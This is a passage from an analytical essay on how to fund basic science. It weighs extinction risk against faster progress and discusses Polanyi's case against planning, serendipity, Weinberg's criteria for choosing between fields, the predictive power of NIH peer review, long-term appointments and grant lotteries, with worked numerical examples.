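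Clancy's model offers a way to test that belief. A programme that speeds up science by a year also brings the danger forward by a year, so it has to reduce the yearly risk by about 2% to keep the total risk of extinction from rising. Clancy estimates that, without special effort, a year of better science would reduce the yearly risk by only 0.26%. The safety work would have to provide most of the remaining reduction, and Berger and Oehlsen give no figures to show that it does.

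### Counting remote benefits and harms by the same rule

Advocates of basic science often want it credited for benefits that nobody can foresee, but its harms can be just as hard to foresee. Quantum physics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, and also to nuclear weapons. An account of its payoffs that includes the benefits also has to include the weapons and the chance of a future nuclear war.

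Suppose a project costs $100 million and has ordinary benefits worth $150 million. It also has a one in 10 million chance of a breakthrough worth $2,000 trillion, and an equal chance of a disaster that costs $3,000 trillion. The verdict depends on which remote outcomes the analyst includes:

| What the analyst counts | Net expected value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary benefits only | 50 |
| Ordinary benefits and the breakthrough | 250 |
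| Ordinary benefits and the disaster | −250 |
| Everything | −50 |

An analyst can defend the first answer by ignoring all very small chances, or the last by counting them all. The other two answers require one rule for outcomes the analyst likes and another for outcomes the analyst dislikes. A physicist who asks a government to consider a one-in-a-million chance of a revolutionary technology can't dismiss an equal chance of catastrophe as too small to discuss. Likewise, an opponent who wants to stop a project because of imagined disasters can't demand proof of every benefit.

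A consistent rule can still give a benefit and a harm different weights if the evidence differs. Cosmic rays are good evidence that a collider won't destroy the Earth, and nothing comparable shows that it won't lead to a useful technology. Extinction would also be permanent, whereas if a laboratory misses a discovery, someone else will probably make it later.

A high discount rate makes the loss of future generations to extinction count for less, but consistency requires applying the same rate to the benefits of basic science. In Clancy's model, the danger arrives about 60 years before the average person gains anything, so a high rate also weakens the ordinary case for science.

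A funder earns less credit for a discovery that another laboratory would soon have made. Similarly, a country that bans a dangerous experiment prevents less harm if scientists abroad will do it anyway, and more if they follow its example.

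## Choosing projects when their results cannot be predicted

Many scientists think that only scientists can choose which research to fund, because nobody can predict what it will find. The best-known version of this argument is in Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* (1962), which compares research to a huge jigsaw puzzle that a team has to finish quickly. If the helpers each take some of the pieces home, hardly any will fit together. They do much better in one room, where everyone can see each new piece go in and look for the next. A supervisor who dictated every move would slow the team to the speed of one person. Scientists already work like the team in the room, because each reads what the others publish and picks a problem accordingly.

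The argument has five steps:

1. Each advance depends on earlier ones that nobody has made yet, so nobody can plan a series of them.
2. The person working closest to a gap in knowledge is the best judge of what might fill it.
3. A practical use depends on further discoveries as well, so it is "doubly unpredictable".
4. A funder that steers research towards a use will therefore slow science down, and can't count on getting the use.
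5. So scientists should choose their own problems, and money should go where scientists see the most promise.

Polanyi supports the third step with an example of his own failure to foresee an application. In January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC discussion programme what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of one, 40 years after Einstein had published it. Within months, the atomic bomb had turned mass into energy, as the theory predicted.

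The story is weaker evidence than it looks, because Polanyi and Russell lacked information that others had. Soon after nuclear fission was discovered at the end of 1938, physicists saw that such a weapon might be possible, and by January 1945 thousands of people were secretly building it. But Einstein could not have foreseen the bomb when he began, since a dozen or more major discoveries still had to come. So a use becomes easier to predict as it gets closer, and by 1940 a government could sensibly steer physicists towards the bomb.

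Polanyi also describes a failed attempt at planning. In 1945 the committee that distributed state money to British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list, which he found vague and trivial. After a year the Society recommended seven new schools of research, with almost no effect that he could see. He concluded that a central authority can't improve on what scientists do spontaneously. One case is weak support for such a broad conclusion, and he says his argument excludes industrial and government laboratories, where steering had the best chance of working.

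Polanyi's hostility to planning had political roots. Kaaronen (2018), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Scientific Inquiry*, recounts that in Moscow in 1935 the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin told Polanyi that under socialism scientists would spontaneously turn to the problems of the current Five-Year Plan. The Soviet government later suppressed genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity. But a ministry that pays biologists to study malaria only chooses their topic and doesn't dictate what they must believe, as Lysenko's backers did. Kaaronen accepts that science needs the state. His milder worry is that impact assessments and targeted grants push researchers to exploit what they already know instead of exploring. That may be true, but his comparisons with ant colonies and immune cells can't show how much exploration a research budget should pay for.

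Even if every step holds, the argument establishes only the fastest way to advance science. It doesn't follow that free scientists will produce the most cures or jobs, which is what Bush promised. Polanyi didn't promise that. He thought voters would pay to explore the nature of things, as private benefactors had, and that universities should have the courage to ask them to.

### What unpredictability leaves open

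Pamuk points out that unpredictability alone is no reason to prefer scientists' choices to anyone else's. If nobody can tell which projects will succeed, a funder might as well give every applicant an equal share or choose by lottery. To justify leaving the choice to scientists, Polanyi must also assume that science is like a jigsaw, with a single picture that fills in steadily, so that only a few pieces can come next and specialists can see which they are.

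The philosopher Thomas Kuhn rejected that picture in the same year. He argued that scientists mostly solve puzzles within a shared framework, and that the most radical discoveries come when the framework breaks down, which its adherents resist. Pamuk adds that when research depends on grants, the scientists who control them can protect their framework by refusing to fund its challengers. The revolutionaries Kuhn described, such as Copernicus and Einstein, worked before the profession had that power.

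Polanyi's argument also has an internal tension. He wants money to go to "the most promising scientists and subjects", so he must think that scientists can predict something. But then a funder can ask them for odds, and if they can't predict anything, their choices deserve no special weight. The best reply on his behalf is that specialists can foresee the next step but not where it will eventually lead. A microbiologist may know which enzyme to isolate next without knowing whether anyone will ever use it. This is a good reason to let specialists choose between proposals in their own field, but it gives them no special authority over how much a country should spend on that field, because they know little more than anyone else about where it will lead.

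### Unforeseen uses and unforeseen findings

Bedessem and Ruphy (2016), in *Serendipity*, observe that people who call research unpredictable may mean two things. A finding may have a use that nobody foresaw, as when quantum theory made lasers possible. Or the finding itself may be a surprise that opens a new line of research. Henri Becquerel, for example, discovered radioactivity in 1896 after a uranium crystal fogged a photographic plate he had left beside it. In the 1960s, researchers studying how an electric field affects bacteria noticed that the cells had stopped dividing. Platinum from the electrode had formed a compound, cisplatin, which later proved to work against tumours.

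Defenders of free research usually assume that curiosity produces more of these surprising findings. Bedessem and Ruphy argue that it produces fewer. By a surprise they mean a result that the ideas behind the experiment can't explain, and they name two conditions that make one less likely:

- The experiment isolates its object tightly. Researchers who shut out every outside influence also shut out causes they don't know about.
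- The theory behind the experiment explains a great deal. Researchers are rightly slow to abandon such a theory, so they tend to adjust it to fit an odd result. It also leads them all to run similar experiments.

The search for the Higgs boson is an example of tight control. Physicists built the apparatus to find a particle that theorists had predicted in 1964, so finding it was hardly a surprise. Cancer research shows the effect of a dominant theory. Because the accepted view was that cancer begins with mutations in a cell's genes, laboratories everywhere looked for mutations. When researchers found large-scale disorder in the genomes of some tumours, which the theory had not predicted, supporters of the theory added the assumption that cancer cells are genetically unstable.

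People with a practical problem often can't wait for a complete theory. Early radiotherapists had no general account of cancer, so they tried many doses, distances and schedules, and devised separate small models to explain the results. More recently, researchers found that tumours contain high levels of a protein that helps blood vessels grow, and designed drugs such as Avastin to block it. In some cases the drug stimulated tumour growth, and researchers began to study why. Bedessem and Ruphy conclude that use-inspired research is the better source of surprises.

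The two conditions are convincing, but the conclusion doesn't follow for basic science as a whole, because much of it is very different from particle physics. Thomas Brock, who found the heat-loving bacterium that later made PCR easier, was sampling a hot spring, where he had little control over conditions and no grand theory to defend. By Bedessem and Ruphy's standards, that was a good place to look for surprises. The researchers who came across cisplatin were studying bacteria, not looking for a cancer drug. A funder that wants surprises should ask how tightly researchers would control what they study and how many approaches others in their field are trying, whether or not the work has an intended use.

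The argument in *Serendipity* considers only how often surprises happen, but surprises also differ in value. One result that overturns a theory of all matter may be worth more than a hundred drugs with unexpected effects. Tightly controlled experiments also make it easier to tell a real anomaly from a mistake.

A defender of free research can also reply that researchers need freedom to change direction if they are to follow up a surprise. Bedessem and Ruphy accept this but deny that it favours curiosity-driven research. A funder can let researchers choose their own route to a practical goal, and it can hold the winner of a curiosity-driven grant to a detailed plan. They are right, because researchers need permission to drop the plan, and a funder can write that into either kind of grant.

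Following up a chance observation can take much more than one person's insight, as Copeland (2019) shows in *On Serendipity in Science* using the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. The pathologist Robin Warren noticed the bacteria during routine work, at a time when doctors thought the stomach was sterile. Attempts to grow them in the laboratory failed until a four-day weekend left the samples there for five days instead of two. Warren's colleague Barry Marshall then needed the right contacts and a lot of stubbornness to convince specialists. Only after all this could anyone call the first sighting a lucky discovery. A funder can't select for serendipity, because people recognise it only in hindsight, but can encourage early publication and support a varied community of researchers, both of which Copeland thinks help people make use of accidents.

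### RNA interference as a test case

Cells can silence a gene by using short pieces of RNA to destroy the messages that carry its instructions. Andrew Fire and Craig Mello won a Nobel Prize in 2006 for their work on this process, called RNA interference, and American regulators approved the first drug based on it in 2018. In *L'imprévisibilité de la science*, Bedessem (2018) examines how French scientists have used the discovery to defend free research. One of them, the biologist Alain Prochiantz, cited experiments on the colour of petunias as an example of what pure curiosity can achieve.

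In 1990, Napoli, Jorgensen and a colleague reported that they had given purple petunias an extra copy of a pigment gene, expecting a deeper purple. Instead, petals turned white, because the extra gene had somehow shut down both copies. The result was a surprise, but the work had a commercial aim. A company, DNA Plant Technology, was paying for it, and the researchers were trying to create a new variety to sell. Bedessem thinks this aim even helped, because white flowers were a problem that somebody had to explain.

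Biologists had known since 1984 that they could block a gene by injecting RNA that matched its messenger RNA. The basic research that followed included Fire and Mello's experiments on worms. In their 1998 paper, they and their colleagues wrote that, "to our surprise", double-stranded RNA had proved much more effective than either strand alone. That finding was central to the eventual explanation of how injected RNA blocks genes. Bedessem therefore goes too far in describing this research as routine work that produced only expected results.

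So the petunia research is a poor example of what curiosity alone can do, but the worm research shows that basic science also produced a surprise. Biologists came to understand the process by combining the two lines of work. A funder that required a practical aim, or prohibited one, would have supported only one of them.

### Forecasting a group of projects

A funder with records of similar projects can forecast roughly how many will succeed without knowing which ones, much as an insurer forecasts house fires. In the study that followed 101 promising medical findings, five led to a licensed treatment within about two decades. At that rate, a funder considering 200 similar findings could expect about ten to do so. This forecast is useful but rough, because with only five successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

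Polanyi's argument is therefore a stronger objection to forecasting the results of single projects than to using expected value. It applies more strongly to giant colliders, because funders have no such record for them.

Some individual projects are predictable too. *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) gives the example of the Human Genome Project. When it began in 1990, existing techniques were good enough to guarantee that it would eventually succeed, and the main doubt was whether it would take 15 years. The scientists had a working draft in ten years.

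Funders also face odds that are little more than guesses. Franzoni and Stephan compare two proposals that are each given a 20% chance of success. One uses a method that has worked in about 20% of past cases. The other is so new that the reviewer guessed 20%. Their expected values are equal, but most people prefer the known odds.

A funder that can back more projects later may do better with a project whose chance of success is uncertain than with one whose chance is known. Suppose each project costs $1 million and a success is worth $4 million. A project known to have a 20% chance of success returns $0.8 million on average, so the funder should turn it down. Suppose also that a new method either works 40% of the time or never works, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The first project to try it also has a 20% chance of success and loses $0.2 million on average. But if it succeeds,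 the funder learns that the method works 40% of the time and can back ten more projects that gain an average of $0.6 million each. These later projects add 0.2 × 10 × $0.6 million = $1.2 million to the expected value of the first, so trying the method gains $1 million on average. This is a good reason to try new approaches, as long as the funder is willing to stop when they fail.

### Weinberg's criteria for choosing between fields

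Specialists can compare two proposals in oceanography, but few people can compare oceanography with particle physics. In *Criteria for scientific choice* (1964), Alvin Weinberg, who ran the nuclear research centre Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wanted a scale of values for such choices. He had first published his criteria in 1963, and Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* summarises them. The two criteria internal to a field are whether it is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. The three external criteria are its value to technology, to society and to other sciences.

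He thought the external criteria mattered more, and he graded five fields. His assessments, which *Criteria for scientific choice I, II* quotes at length, come to roughly this:

| Field | Readiness and people | Value to other sciences | Value to technology and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Highest grades | A+ | Very high |
| High-energy physics | Excellent | Poor | "Essentially nil" |
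| Nuclear energy | Very ripe, good people | Wide | Very high |
| Behavioural sciences | Good people, unclear how to proceed | Mainly to one another | High |
| Crewed space flight | Good people, readiness unclear | Remote | Remote |

The results of molecular biology have justified its grade. High-energy physics has had few direct uses. The World Wide Web began at CERN, but grading the physics would not have predicted it. Nuclear energy has done worse than he hoped. He thought a tenth of the effort going into crewed space flight could, within 10 to 15 years, produce reactors that would supply energy for millions of years. Such reactors still provide almost none of the world's electricity, though governments may not have made the effort he had in mind.

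Weinberg gave high marks to the field his own laboratory worked in. In Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two Open Letters*, the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who was then running CERN, accepted all three external criteria but disputed Weinberg's low grade for high-energy physics. Scientists who agree on the criteria can evidently still disagree on the grades, especially when they have their own laboratories to fund.

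In a second paper, Weinberg suggested funding basic research as a fixed percentage of spending on the applied fields that might use it, so that biology's budget would follow those of medicine and agriculture. Many companies used a similar rule in the 1940s, spending a constant share of sales on research. Weinberg's rule avoids predicting discoveries, but it leaves fields with few applications, such as cosmology, with almost nothing.

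Grades like these are useful to a ministry dividing a budget among fields, if people from outside those fields do the grading. The ministry should distrust the grades if graders with different interests disagree, or if a field keeps getting high grades while the date for its promised results keeps getting later.

### How much peer review can tell a funder

Within a field, funders usually ask specialists to score proposals. According to Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, a number of studies find that such reviews predict later impact. One, by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha, covers more than 130,000 grants that the NIH made between 1980 and 2008. Reviewers' scores gave each application a percentile rank, with 0 the best. Li and Agha compared grants from the same field and year, and allowed for each applicant's past work, experience and institution. A rank about ten points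 worse went with lower output on every measure:

| Result of the grant | Difference |
|---|---|
| Papers | −7% |
| Citations of those papers | −15% |
| Papers among the most-cited 1% | −19% |
| Papers among the most-cited 0.1% | −22% |
| Patents that drew on the research | −14% |

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. It finds that among the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, the scores explain only about 1% of the differences in output.

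Both readings are correct. In the second analysis, each point of rank is worth about 9.6 citations, so a grant ranked 5 receives 96 more on average than one ranked 15. But the grants in Li and Agha's data averaged 291 citations with a standard deviation of 574. If citations followed a bell curve, which they don't quite, the better-ranked grant would receive more citations only about 55% of the time. A funder choosing between two proposals therefore learns very little from their ranks. But if it backs 1,000 proposals ranked 5 instead of 1,000 ranked 15, it can be almost certain of getting more citations in total, with an expected gain per grant of about a third of the average.

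Citations aren't practical benefits, and these studies cover only funded grants, so they can't show what the NIH missed. Many scientists suspect that panels reject risky work. Franzoni and Stephan cite evidence that reviewers disfavour novel approaches, and recall the saying "no crystal, no grant" from a protein-structure programme, where applicants had to show that they already had the crystal they needed. Some researchers therefore use one grant to do the risky part of the next project, which only people who already have a grant can do.

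Li and Agha found no sign that review panels were too cautious. Good ranks from the panels predicted the most-cited papers even better than they predicted ordinary output. This is reassuring about the funded proposals, but the data would not include any kind of proposal that panels always reject.

Franzoni and Stephan want reviewers to state the value of a result and its probability separately, so that doubts about success don't hide what success would be worth. NIH reviewers instead score five criteria and then give an overall score without a formula. Suppose a project's main result is worth 80 points out of 100 and has a 20% chance, and a by-product is worth 40 points and has a 50% chance. The expected score is 0.2 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 36. (Franzoni and Stephan's own formula gives 48, because it adds a term for getting both results, which the first two terms already include.)

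If nobody can estimate the odds, one suggestion is to pay for a first stage to find out. IceCube, a detector at the South Pole for particles called neutrinos, began in 1988 with $50,000 to study the ice. The team expected to find clear enough ice about 500 metres down, but it was 1,000 metres deeper. The National Science Foundation began to pay for the full detector only in 2000, after a trial version.

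A cheap pilot can make a project worth pursuing even if funding it outright would lose money on average. Suppose a $20 million project has a 10% chance of producing a $100 million benefit, for an average loss of $10 million. A $1 million pilot can first test the idea, passing every workable idea and one in nine unworkable ones. A fifth of ideas pass, and half of those work, so funding the project after a pass gains $30 million on average. Including the pilot, the plan is worth 0.2 × $30 million − $1 million = $5 million on average.

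Peer review is most useful to a funder that makes many grants in an established field. The funder can check whether peer review is failing by tracking rejected proposals that other funders supported. If those projects do as well as the ones it chose, its panels are doing little to improve the selection.

### Funding people for longer

Since good researchers change their plans as they learn, a funder can choose the researchers and leave the plans to them. Polanyi recommended this to universities, citing Manchester's chair of physics. The university wanted the best physicist rather than a particular subject, so the chair went in turn to leaders in spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays. The list is very impressive and includes Ernest Rutherford, but it is another example of success that leaves out the failures.

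In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso published a better test. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, appointed biomedical scientists for five years at a time, tolerated early failure and let them change direction. The economists compared these scientists with similarly accomplished ones who depended on NIH project grants. They estimated that a Hughes appointment led to 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. The Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier paper, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

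The appointments brought generous funding and prestige as well as time, so the longer term may not account for all of the benefit. The institute may also have noticed promise that doesn't show up in a publication record.

Proposals contain useful information too. Li and Agha found that a rank ten points worse went with about 20% fewer citations, and still with 15% fewer after they controlled for applicants' records and backgrounds. So about three quarters of what the ranks predicted came from something reviewers could not have learned from a CV, and a funder that ignored proposals would lose that information.

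Long appointments suit people with a strong record in a field that changes quickly, but they disadvantage newcomers, who have no record yet. A funder should worry if it renews almost everyone regardless of what they have done, or if the people it appoints do no better than those it narrowly turned down.

### Drawing lots

Pamuk suggests distributing part of the money by lottery among proposals that meet a quality threshold. A lottery sacrifices least where reviewers' scores are least informative. In Li and Agha's data, grants ranked near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants ranked near 10. Between ranks 20 and 30, the difference was 0.0004. If a funder's cut-off falls in that range, a lottery among the proposals near it would lose almost none of these highly cited papers.

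A lottery that included more proposals would lose more citations. Suppose a funder has enough money for half of the proposals ranked 20 or better. If it draws lots instead of funding the top half, the average rank of its grants worsens from 5 to 10. At 9.6 citations a point, it loses about 48 citations per grant, roughly a sixth of the average.

Several funders have tried lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. In a survey of applicants published in 2020, 63% of those who replied found the method acceptable for these grants, but only 40% wanted it for other kinds. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, so it doesn't seem to save much work. The Swiss National Science Foundation began drawing lots in 2021 to choose between proposals that its panels can't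 rank against each other. The British Academy began a trial with small grants in 2022 and later reported a more diverse group of applicants and winners. These results suggest that lotteries are workable and may spread money more fairly, but they don't show whether lotteries lead to better research.

A lottery is suitable for choosing among many inexpensive proposals when reviewers can't tell which are better. If lottery winners with higher review scores go on to do clearly better than those with lower scores, the funder should have used the scores to choose.

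Lotteries can also help to measure what grants achieve. Since only luck separates winners from losers, the losers show what would have happened without the money, which researchers have to guess in most studies of research funding. But important results are rare, so the comparison needs a lot of people. Suppose a grant raises a researcher's chance of an important result from 2% to 4%. With 200 people in each group, the funder should expect eight such results among the winners and four among the losers, a difference that could easily be due to luck. The funder would need more than 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, so small funders would have to pool their results.
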